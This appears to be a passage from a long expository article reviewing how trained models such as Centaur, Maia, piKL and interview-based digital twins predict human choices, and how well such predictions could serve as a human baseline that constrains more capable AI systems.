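Hu and Clune produced those thoughts automatically, without people, from the internal states of a program that solved the tasks. Each thought therefore described the real reason for the action that followed. The experiment shows the benefit of accurate records of a process, which human explanations can't be relied on to provide.

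Think-aloud studies used to be small because researchers had to transcribe and classify every recording by hand. Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both steps for 640 people who thought aloud while trying to combine four numbers to make 24. Their software turned each transcript into a map of the combinations the person had tried, though its agreement with human coders was only moderate. Such data suits puzzles with definite steps better than it suits a columnist's opinions.

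Other researchers have trained models to write explanations of people's decisions without any record of what those people thought. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses people's choices between gambles, such as either $27 for certain or a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The method repeats three steps.

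1. The model reads a choice problem and writes twelve answers, each with some reasoning followed by a prediction of what percentage of people chose each option.
2. Each answer earns a reward of 1 minus the gap between the predicted and actual proportions, plus up to 0.5 for putting its reasoning and prediction in the right format.
3. Training makes the answers that earned more than the average of the twelve more likely, and the others less likely.

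The reasoning did not improve the predictions. On 1,462 new problems, the mean squared error was 0.0148 with reasoning, and 0.0144 and 0.0155 for two versions of the same model trained to predict the percentages directly. The differences were not statistically significant, and the typical error was about 12 percentage points for each. An older neural network that took the amounts and probabilities as numbers had done better, with a mean squared error of 0.0113. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller language model, its predictions were significantly worse with reasoning than with direct training.

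The model's reasoning changed with the choices in its training data. When trained on human choices, the model mostly calculated expected values (each amount multiplied by its probability) and mentioned people's aversion to risk. In a control experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of a program that always picks the higher expected value, and the model's reasoning soon focused on calculating and comparing expected values. It still occasionally mentioned risk aversion, although the program had none. Zhu and colleagues suggest this was because the instructions still described the choices as human.

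Even if the predictions had been better, they would not have shown that the model's explanations described how any participant had actually reasoned. Zhu and colleagues compare the training to "learning to reason like a psychologist", and expect it to draw out theories the language model already contains rather than produce new ones. The model's explanations therefore resemble the answers of Nisbett and Bellows' observers, who predicted the effect of academic credentials on judgements of intelligence almost perfectly without having read the file.

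The model also predicts the choices of a group. If 71% of people pick a gamble, some may have calculated its expected value, others may have been attracted by the largest prize, and a few may have pressed the wrong button. An explanation that reaches 71% by weighing expected value against risk aversion may not describe how any of them decided. To test whether a line of reasoning is a particular person's own, researchers could record her thinking aloud and give the transcript to a model that predicts her later choices. If her transcript improved the predictions more than a transcript from someone else who had made the same choices, it would contain information about her that her choices had not revealed.

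## How well trained models predict choices in experiments

Few studies have recorded people thinking aloud, but psychologists have published records of millions of choices. Models trained on those records now predict what people do in many laboratory experiments better than theories psychologists wrote by hand. But acting as a person would through a whole experiment is harder than predicting her next choice, and some models that predict well fail at it.

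### From gambles to 160 experiments

An early success was in predicting choices between gambles. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reported what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, with about 13,000 problems. Theories of such choices usually include a formula for how much an amount of money is worth to a person. Peterson and colleagues wrote the theories as neural networks so that training could find the formula. According to Oh and Gobet, a network trained on these problems captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also recovered the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, a leading account of risky choice in which each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the one before.

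That work covered only gambles. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur to predict choices in many kinds of experiment. They rewrote 160 experiments as plain text, with one transcript per participant that records the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and any feedback. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Most of it concerns learning and decision-making, and the participants come disproportionately from rich Western countries.

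Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Binz and colleagues left these unchanged and trained small additions called adapters. If the base model multiplies its input by a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, an adapter of the kind they used adds the product of a 1,000-by-8 table and an 8-by-1,000 table. This takes 16,000 new numbers instead of a million. In total, the adapters added 0.15% to the size of the base model. Training minimised

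loss = −Σ log p(c | all the text before c),

where the sum covers only the parts of the transcripts that record a person's response, c. This is behavioural cloning, with a language model as the policy. Because the loss left out the instructions and feedback, Centaur gained nothing by learning to predict the experimenter.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods in nats, where lower is better.

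| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44) to the choice the person made. Llama typically gave it 56%, and the cognitive models 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The training data included choices between two slot machines and among four or more, but never among three.

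The comparison with cognitive models somewhat overstates Centaur's advantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such a model to one person and then predict that person's other choices. Binz and colleagues used a single set of parameters for everyone in each cognitive model, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier part of her transcript. In the task with three slot machines, the cognitive model used parameters from a task with two machines. It scored 0.98, little better than the 1.10 it would have scored by giving each machine a probability of one third.

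Centaur was not trained on response times, but its uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. Statistical models based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the cognitive models'.

### What a larger model adds

Centaur's size contributes little to its accuracy on familiar experiments. A preprint by Oh and Gobet found that training on human choices improved the scores of eight comparable models by an average of 0.188 nats. Using a Qwen model 23 times larger than the smallest one improved the score after training by only 0.019 nats. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur. That reproduction scored 0.524, compared with 0.44 for the original, partly because they averaged over experiments instead of individual responses.

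Model size matters more on new experiments, where the eight models' scores span 0.244 nats instead of 0.028. The next table shows the gain in nats from making a model ten times larger.

| Model family | Familiar, before training on human choices | Familiar, after | New, before | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

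Training on human choices nearly removes larger models' advantage on experiments like those in the training data, but leaves most of it on new ones. All fourteen trained models in the study beat the best model without this training, Qwen3-14B, on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on new ones. For new situations, a large base model that has never trained on human choices may be a better baseline agent than a small one that has.

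Collecting more choices from the same experiments would probably not help much. The largest Qwen model improved less each time Oh and Gobet doubled the training data, by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008 nats. They kept all 160 experiments in every version of the data, so they could not measure the benefit of adding new kinds of experiment, which they expect to be greater. They also note that nobody has tested these models on outcomes more extreme than those in Psych-101. The most important predictions of a baseline for a powerful AI system might concern outcomes that no experimenter could ethically produce.

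A model does not need to be a language model to predict choices very well in familiar experiments. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, trained a network called CORE on data from 137 experiments. Its 452,608 parameters are arranged as a stack of memories that store the difference between each new input and what the memory already predicts. On new participants, CORE's total score works out to 0.44 nats per choice, against 0.65 for Centaur (lower is better). CORE had an advantage because it had trained on other participants from all of these experiments, while Centaur's training data covered only some of them.

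### What post-training takes away

The study of post-training by Binz and colleagues, also a preprint, used Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101 with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. It measured the harm from post-training with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, both below the 0.2 that conventionally counts as a small effect.

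Post-training makes models match people slightly less well, and this effect is growing. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between base and post-trained versions was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models matched people better with each generation, but someone who replaced an old chatbot with a new one as a stand-in for people would get only part of that improvement. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning.

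One possible explanation is that post-training makes models too certain. In the earlier shop clerk example, a model that assigned a 99% probability to a refund instead of the correct 80% had a much worse negative log-likelihood, but still rated a refund as the most likely option.

Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people's choices correctly less often than base models in experiments with a fixed set of options. Excess certainty alone can't explain this, so post-training must have changed which option the models rated most likely in some cases, as well as how sure they were.

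Raising a model's temperature, a setting that evens out its probabilities, can't correct the model when it puts the wrong option first. It makes the model less certain but never changes the order of the options. At a high enough temperature, the 99% for a refund would fall to 80%, but a refund would still be the most likely choice.

Adding personal details about participants to the prompt made almost no difference, but training on human choices helped. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur matched people better than the model it started from (average d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). Binz and colleagues compared two models of the same size, so their result is compatible with Oh and Gobet's finding that small trained models often perform worse than a larger untrained one. Further training can make a model more or less like people, depending on what the training rewards.

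### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

All of these scores come from predicting one choice at a time. The model receives a record of everything the person has done so far, assigns probabilities to her next choice, and then receives her actual choice. When a model makes the choices itself, the record contains its own choices instead, so a mistake can affect everything that follows.

Namazova and colleagues use two slot machines to illustrate the difference between predicting a person's choices and behaving like that person. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swap halfway through 100 rounds. Suppose a person plays the better machine for 50 rounds, takes five more rounds to notice the swap, and plays the other machine for the last 45. She repeats her previous choice 98 out of 99 times. A model that always gives a probability of 98/99 to repeating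 the last choice has a prediction loss of 0.056 nats per choice, far below the 0.693 for a coin flip. But this model ignores wins and losses. When it plays on its own, it starts on a random machine and wins 50 of the 100 rounds on average, while the person would win about 77.

The same problem may affect a baseline agent even if it never acts. When a designer penalises a stronger system for departing from the baseline, the baseline has to predict what a person would do after the actions the system has already taken. Those actions may form a history that no person has ever produced.

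Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur both on predicting choices and on acting alone. For the task in which the slot machines swap, they used choices generated by a simple learning program rather than by people. Centaur predicted the program's choices better than Llama did. When it acted alone, however, it responded only weakly to the swap, adapting less than Llama, and in some runs it never changed machines.

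In the horizon task, people get either one or six free choices between two slot machines. They explore more when they have six choices, because they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted human choices in this task about as well as a specialised model, but it did not explore more with six choices when it made its own.

This result seems to conflict with a simulation in the original Centaur paper. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, acting alone in the horizon task, earned an average of 54.12 points compared with 52.78 for people, and explored for information to a similar degree. They judged the earnings equivalent because they differed by less than 3 points. But that margin is wide enough that it would also include random choice, which earned an average of 50.0 points when Hou (2026) ran a version of the task in *S1CogBench*. The similarity in exploration is harder to dismiss,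 though the two studies may have measured different parts of the behaviour. Binz and colleagues estimated how much extra value each simulated participant placed on information, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often simulated participants chose the better machine as the rounds went on.

Binz and colleagues reported other evidence that Centaur can act like a person. In a task with two linked decisions, some simulated participants planned ahead, some repeated whatever had paid off, and others mixed the two, as people do. In another study, participants guessed how others would move in economic games. Centaur guessed people's moves correctly 64% of the time and a computer program's 35% of the time. Human participants also found the program harder to guess.

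### When good players predict people badly

Hou's study, a single-author preprint, mostly concerns "System One" decision models, which return a choice with probabilities instead of writing text. It compares seven open models on 24 psychological tasks. One is Minitaur, a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. Feedback after each card shows whether she used the right rule, and the rule changes from time to time. The table shows how well the models predicted people's choices and how accurately the models sorted the cards when acting alone. The "standard method" is how Hou originally turned each model's probabilities into actions.

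| | Predicting people (nats) | Accuracy, standard method | Accuracy, always taking the likeliest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nox, a decision model | 1.552 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Minitaur | 1.344 | 28.2% | 34.3% |
| Random choice | 1.386 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Learning model fitted to other people | 0.840 | 48.9% | Not reported |
| People | – | 50.0% | – |

With the standard method, Nox sorted cards more accurately than any other open model but predicted people's choices worse than chance. When every model took its most likely option, Minitaur was the best at both. Whether the model that sorts best also predicts people best therefore depends partly on how a researcher turns probabilities into actions. Even so, Minitaur's predictions were only 0.042 nats better than chance, and no open model came close to human accuracy.

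Even Minitaur's higher accuracy came from behaviour unlike a person's. On 48% of trials, it repeated a rule that feedback had just marked as wrong when it always took the most likely option, compared with 7% for people. In another task, where the better of two options changed from time to time, Minitaur chose the same option in all 800 rounds, although the probability it gave that option varied between 56% and 93%.

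In the horizon task, by contrast, Nox was the best open model both at predicting people and at earning points. Despite its good average score, it missed the effect that the experimenters designed the task to reveal. When people had six choices left instead of one, they were 10 percentage points more likely to try the less familiar machine first. Given the same histories, Nox and seven other models predicted changes of between −0.5 and 2.6 points. The test used only six people, but for every model the shortfall was larger than the statistical uncertainty.

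Accuracy can also be misleading, as a memory task shows. Participants learned the right response to each picture in sets of two to six. Given people's past choices and feedback, Nox picked the right response 86% of the time, fairly close to people's 80%. But going from two pictures to six lowered people's accuracy by 12.7 percentage points and Nox's by only 4.8. Minitaur's accuracy fell by 11.3 points, close to the human figure, but its overall accuracy was only 49%, far below people's.

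CORE did better at acting alone. Binz and Schulz ran it on simulated versions of 47 experiments and checked for 67 effects that the original studies had found in people. CORE reproduced 50 of them, including all 11 in exploration tasks but only 7 of 12 in tasks about language and social judgement. Binz and Schulz attribute that weaker result to its lack of knowledge from outside the laboratory. It also missed some effects involving planning and learning over time. An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the right direction, so its size could still differ from the size in people. CORE had also trained on human choices from these experiments, whereas a baseline agent in a new situation could not have trained on human choices from that situation.

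Imperfect simulated participants may still be useful in research, because researchers can discard theories that fail with real people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to simulate 25 participants in each of fifty experiments, then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. According to its title, such theories "can generalize to humans". A baseline agent, however, may have to work where nobody can check its predictions.

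### Tests of newer commercial models

The largest comparisons use open models because researchers need the probability that a model assigned to each response, which companies don't always make available. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) worked around this by posing each of 300 human decisions to five recent language models 150 times and counting how often the answer matched the person's. With prompts that included retrieved material, the models came close to Centaur's reported fit without training on Psych-101, though the paper cautions that the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

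Hou tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 74 card-sorting decisions taken from two people's sessions, and they sorted 64% to 66% of the cards correctly. The open models sorted 19% to 43% correctly on the same decisions, and people averaged 50% over the full test. The Claude models may be better than people at sorting cards, which would make them less accurate copies of human decision-making.

Hou also asked the smallest of them, Haiku, to state probabilities for people's choices. In the horizon task it scored 0.390 nats, slightly better than the specialised model's 0.400, though with only six participants. In two tasks about the meaning of polite or indirect remarks, its score was infinite because it gave zero probability to answers that some people chose. Some of its other probabilities for polite remarks were so close to the published human results that Hou could not rule out that those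 results were in its training data.

Some recent models are also more consistent than people tend to be. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99.2% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and 2.6% of the time when it was lower. At those rates, it would give the same answer to a repeated question at least 95% of the time. In the studies of repeated choices described earlier, people gave the same answer 70% to 80% of the time, although their choices were often between options closer in value.

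Letting a model set its own goals is a harder test of whether it acts like a person. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur through such a task 50 times each and compared them with human participants. The models chose different goals from people. These models date from 2025, and no study has yet compared the newest commercial models with people on the scale of Psych-201.

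## Models of game players and of particular people

Online games record far more human decisions than laboratory experiments do. By 2020, people had played over a billion games on the chess website Lichess, which stores every position, every move and the time each player took. Lichess gives each player a rating, averaging about 1,500, that rises with wins and falls with losses. Researchers can therefore build a model of players at one skill level and test it on hundreds of thousands of their moves.

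### Copying players of one skill level

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine neural networks, together called Maia, to predict a person's next move. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band. The lowest band started at 1100 and the highest at 1900.

Ordinary chess programs predict people's moves poorly, even when weakened. Versions of the program Stockfish with limited look-ahead matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. The strongest versions best predicted players of almost every level, including weak ones, so weakening Stockfish did not make it resemble a weak player. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46%, but each version did about equally well on players of all levels. The Maia networks matched between 46% and 53%, and each best predicted players rated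 close to those it had trained on.

| Lowest rating in the training band | Lowest rating in the band it predicts best | Moves matched in that band |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Nobody knows how close these figures are to the noise ceiling, because few positions after the opening occur often enough to measure how much players' moves vary.

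A network can predict players' moves well and still play better than they do. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the Maia model trained on players rated around 1100 earned a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess. Suppose that in some position players choose the right move 40% of the time and each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. A program that always plays the most likely move will match them as often as any program could, but it will never make a mistake there. Drawing moves at random from the predicted probabilities would reproduce the mistakes.

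Maia's successors match human players' moves more often. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input. Allie, introduced in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), predicts the next move from the earlier moves, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared all of these models on 884,049 positions from Lichess.

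| Model | Moves matched | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Maia (network closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% | 92 million |

GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicted human moves better than Maia and Maia-2, but unlike them it received the earlier moves of each game, which can reveal a player's plans. Maia-3 uses the seven previous positions, and adding more didn't help. It predicts strong players' moves better than weak players'. In a separate test on slower games, *Matilda* (2026) reports that Maia-3 matched 52% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61% of moves by those rated 2500 to 2800.

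### What the clock explains

Most chess games have a time limit, and players make more mistakes when they are about to run out. Neither Maia nor Maia-3 takes the clock as an input, and the training data for both exclude all moves after a player drops below 30 seconds. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks on games that included these moves, and gave only one of them the clock.

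The network with the clock matched 56.2% of all the players' moves, and the network without it matched 55.5%. When players had less than 5% of their time left, the figures were 59.1% and 56.6%. Dziwniel and Lu also drew moves from each network and used Stockfish to measure how much each move lost compared with the best available, in hundredths of a pawn. People's average loss rose from 60 when they had plenty of time to 136 when they had almost none. With almost no time left, the network without the clock lost about 15 less than people did, while the network with the clock was within 2 of them.

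To check that the clock itself caused the difference, the researchers changed the network's clock input while keeping the positions the same. People who were short of time blundered in 11.6% of these positions. The network with the clock blundered in 11.4% when it received the actual time and in 9.0% when it received a false clock showing plenty of time. The network without a clock blundered in 9.5%.

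Players had less than 5% of their time left in only about 3% of the test positions, so this error, like other rare ones, barely affects the average score. Maia-3 never trained on such positions. A larger network that Dziwniel and Lu trained with clock information beat it by 4.9 percentage points on these positions, but by only 0.4 points under the conditions in which Maia-3's developers had tested it.

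### When search makes a model less human

Strong chess programs search, meaning they try out possible moves and replies before choosing. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even a short search lowered Maia's match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. A search may find a queen sacrifice that wins the game six moves later. Playing it makes a program stronger, but worse at predicting players at a level where most would never notice it.

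Yet a model without search also fails to match people who plan ahead. The Maia trained on the highest band plays worse than the people it copies, except in very fast games, where they have little time to plan. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that search can improve predictions if it stays close enough to the human model. Their search repeatedly examines the move a with the highest value of

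Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1),

and finally prefers the moves it has examined most. Q(a) is the average result the search has found for the move, and τ(a) is its probability under the human model. N is the number of times the search has examined any move in this position, and n(a) is the number of times it has examined this one. A large c keeps the search close to moves people often play, and a small c lets it follow the results it finds. The table shows the percentage of human moves matched.

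| Players predicted | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated from 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated from 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated from 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

Search improved predictions most for the stronger chess players, and the best c for them was lower. Jacob and colleagues think this is because stronger players plan more deeply. Many settings of the search improved both prediction and strength. With some settings, the model with search won more than 90% of games against the same model without it, and still predicted people's moves better.

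### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form alliances, write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once. Chess-style search doesn't work when players move simultaneously, so Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL. Each simulated player maximises its expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from a model of human play, which is the same penalty designers use to train language models.

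1. The human model proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. Each simulated player draws an action from its current policy. A second network, trained on human games, estimates how well each player would do.
3. Each player works out what every one of its actions would have scored against the others' choices, and adds this to the action's running total, V(a).
4. Each player makes the probability of action a proportional to exp[(ηV(a) + tλη ln τ(a)) / (1 + tλη)], where t is the number of rounds so far and η controls how quickly the policy changes.
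5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the program chooses its real move using the average of its policies over all the rounds.

As t grows, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible, and the expression in step 4 approaches τ(a) × exp(v(a)/λ), where v(a) is the action's average score. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, except that each action's score depends on the other players, whose policies are also held close to human play.

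Suppose the human model gives a player a 90% chance of supporting an ally and a 10% chance of betraying him, and betrayal scores 0.01 more on average. The probability of betrayal rises only to 10.9% with λ = 0.1, but to 99.96% with λ = 0.001.

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in a version of Diplomacy without messages. With λ = 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as well as the human model did, and its score was 1.4 times as high. With λ = 0.001, it scored slightly higher than a search with no penalty and predicted people's orders better than that search did. Unlike search in chess and Go, piKL in Diplomacy didn't clearly predict people better than the human model alone.

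They also prove that the KL divergence from the human model eventually cannot exceed the largest possible score divided by λ. If scores run from 0 to 1, this limit is 10 nats for λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats for λ = 0.001. Both limits are loose, so the program probably stayed close to human play because departing from it usually gained little. That might not be true of a powerful system that could gain a large reward.

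A human model matters more when players can cooperate. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can find a strategy that guarantees it a certain average result against any opponent. No such strategy exists for Diplomacy, where a good move depends on what the other players expect. Jacob and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow local conventions even if another rule would work equally well among identical cars. They also describe an earlier Diplomacy program that started from human play but stopped cooperating well after it was improved by reinforcement learning. Meta's 2022 program Cicero, which negotiates with human players in written messages, used a version of piKL to predict their moves and choose its own.

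### From a skill level to a single player

All of these programs model a typical player. Modelling a particular player takes much more data and improves predictions only slightly. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes an earlier project that adapted Maia to 400 individuals. The personal models beat the general one only for people with about 5,000 recorded games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that adapting Maia-2 to individual players improved its average accuracy by 0.5%.

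Players nevertheless have recognisable styles, and Monroe and colleagues cite research that identified people from a few of their games. These findings are compatible because small differences add up over many moves. Suppose a model of one player predicts her moves better than a model of someone else does, by an average of 0.01 nats per move. That difference is almost useless for guessing her next move, but over 1,000 moves it comes to 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the right model.

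Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested whether models of individuals also reproduce what happens when those people meet. He modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against players outside the group. He then had the models play one another and compared their games with 1,609 real games among the eight. One method of personalising the models mainly made the balance of wins, draws and losses more realistic, while another mainly made the choice of openings more realistic. Of the 40,320 ways to match the second method's eight models to the eight players, the correct one gave the closest fit to the real openings. These models had therefore learned something specific to each player. Neither method reproduced both openings and results well.

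### Interviews with a thousand people

Few people leave thousands of recorded decisions, so other researchers have built models from what people say about themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer question 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer other questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then answered them again two weeks later.

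*Identity from the Outside* (2026) recounts that the original headline result was a normalised score of 85%, compared with about 70% for models given only demographic details. A normalised score is the percentage of a person's answers that the model gets right, divided by the percentage that the person repeats two weeks later. For example, a model that matches 68% of a person's answers scores 85% if the person repeats 80% of them.

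Park and colleagues later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. The first column of the table gives their average results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. The second divides each average by the consistency of people's own answers. The third shows how much of the gap between giving everyone the most common answer and matching that consistency each method closes.

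| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A model can therefore reach a normalised score of 75% without knowing anything about the person. The interviews helped a great deal, but a score of 87% makes the models look closer to individuals than they are.

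People's consistency isn't a true upper limit on a model's accuracy either. The clerk who grants a borderline refund 80% of the time would agree with her own earlier decision only 68% of the time. A model that always predicts a refund would be right 80% of the time, giving it a normalised score of 118%, even though it never predicts a refusal.

The same participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys did not help predict their choices in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated people stayed too close to the choice that earned the most money. Park and colleagues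 suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

### Digital twins that are too alike

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* and got a less favourable result. They created a "digital twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and preferences. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. The researchers preregistered their main measures and compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes.

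| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 or more answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher ones. If two people rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7, twins that both answer 3 are each off by 1 point. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are also each off by 1 point, but they put the two people in the right order. The extra personal information mainly improved this ordering, and only slightly.

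The twins also varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own answers. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, but the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

In a larger study, Psych-201, Binz and colleagues added personal details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers to the records of psychology experiments. These details had little effect on models' predictions of people's responses (d = −0.02 to 0.02, depending on the model), and they did not help even in studies of how behaviour changes with age.

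### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Peng and colleagues calculate correlations across people for each question, and point out that Park's team originally calculated them across questions for each person. If nearly everyone agrees with one statement and rejects another, a model that predicts those two answers for everyone will have a high correlation across questions but none across people, because its predictions don't vary from person to person.

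This can't be the whole explanation, because the interviews raised accuracy on the General Social Survey well above what predicting the same answer for everyone could achieve. How closely the personal information relates to the decision probably matters more. Someone who talks for two hours about her family, work and politics reveals a lot about how she would answer a survey on those subjects. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but estimate that the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. The interview is much less useful for predicting how she will divide money in a game, and her nationality is almost no help in predicting which slot machine she will try next.

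Demographic details helped little in all three studies. They closed only 5% of the gap on the General Social Survey, although they accounted for most of the digital twins' small gain in accuracy. In the psychology experiments, the model's input also included what the person had already done in the session, which may have left age or education little to add. A designer who wants a model of one person would do better to collect decisions like the ones the model will have to predict, as the chess researchers did.

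For some purposes, a model of the average person might be enough. Its predictions will be more reliable because far more data is available, but it weakens the assurance that a system never does anything its user wouldn't do. Suppose a shop trains a baseline on 100 clerks, one of whom approves any claim if bribed. Even a perfect model of the group assigns a 1% probability to approving a fraudulent claim when bribed. If that action scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will take it every time. With a perfect model of one honest clerk as its baseline, the quantilizer would never take it.

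## Whether matching the choices means matching the process

Tests can only show that a model matches an honest clerk on recorded decisions, so nobody can check that it is a perfect copy of her. If the model also decides the way she does, we have good reason to expect it to match her on other decisions too, but her choices alone can't show how she decides.

### Two rules for the same choices

In one experiment that Binz and colleagues analysed with Centaur, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. The experts' reliability ranged from 90% down to 60%. Suppose Ann picks the product with more positive ratings and breaks ties by following the most reliable expert who rated the two differently. Ben always follows that expert, even when the other product has more positive ratings.

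Ann and Ben disagree about only nine of the 120 possible pairs of products with different ratings. In one of the nine, the first and fourth experts like one product, and the second, third and fourth experts like the other. Ann picks the product with three positive ratings, while Ben picks the one with two, because the most reliable expert likes only that one. If an experimenter never shows any of the nine pairs, the experimenter can't tell Ann and Ben apart, however many choices they make. A model trained on Ann's choices could then learn Ben's rule and still get a perfect score.

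The psychologist John Anderson made a more general argument in 1978, during a debate about whether people store mental images as pictures or as sentence-like descriptions. He argued that a theory of either kind can predict the same responses as the other. For example, a theory based on descriptions can include a process that translates each description into a picture, applies the rival theory's operations to it, and translates the result back.

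Critics, including Pylyshyn, replied that matching responses is too weak a test. Translating back and forth takes extra steps, so the two theories might predict different response times even when they predict the same answers. Anderson conceded that physiological evidence could settle the matter. Evidence beyond the responses themselves can narrow the options, as with the three clerks who approved the same share of claims but took different amounts of time. But *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) warns that response times are only an indirect measure, and that a difference in time need not reflect a difference in the mechanism a researcher is studying.

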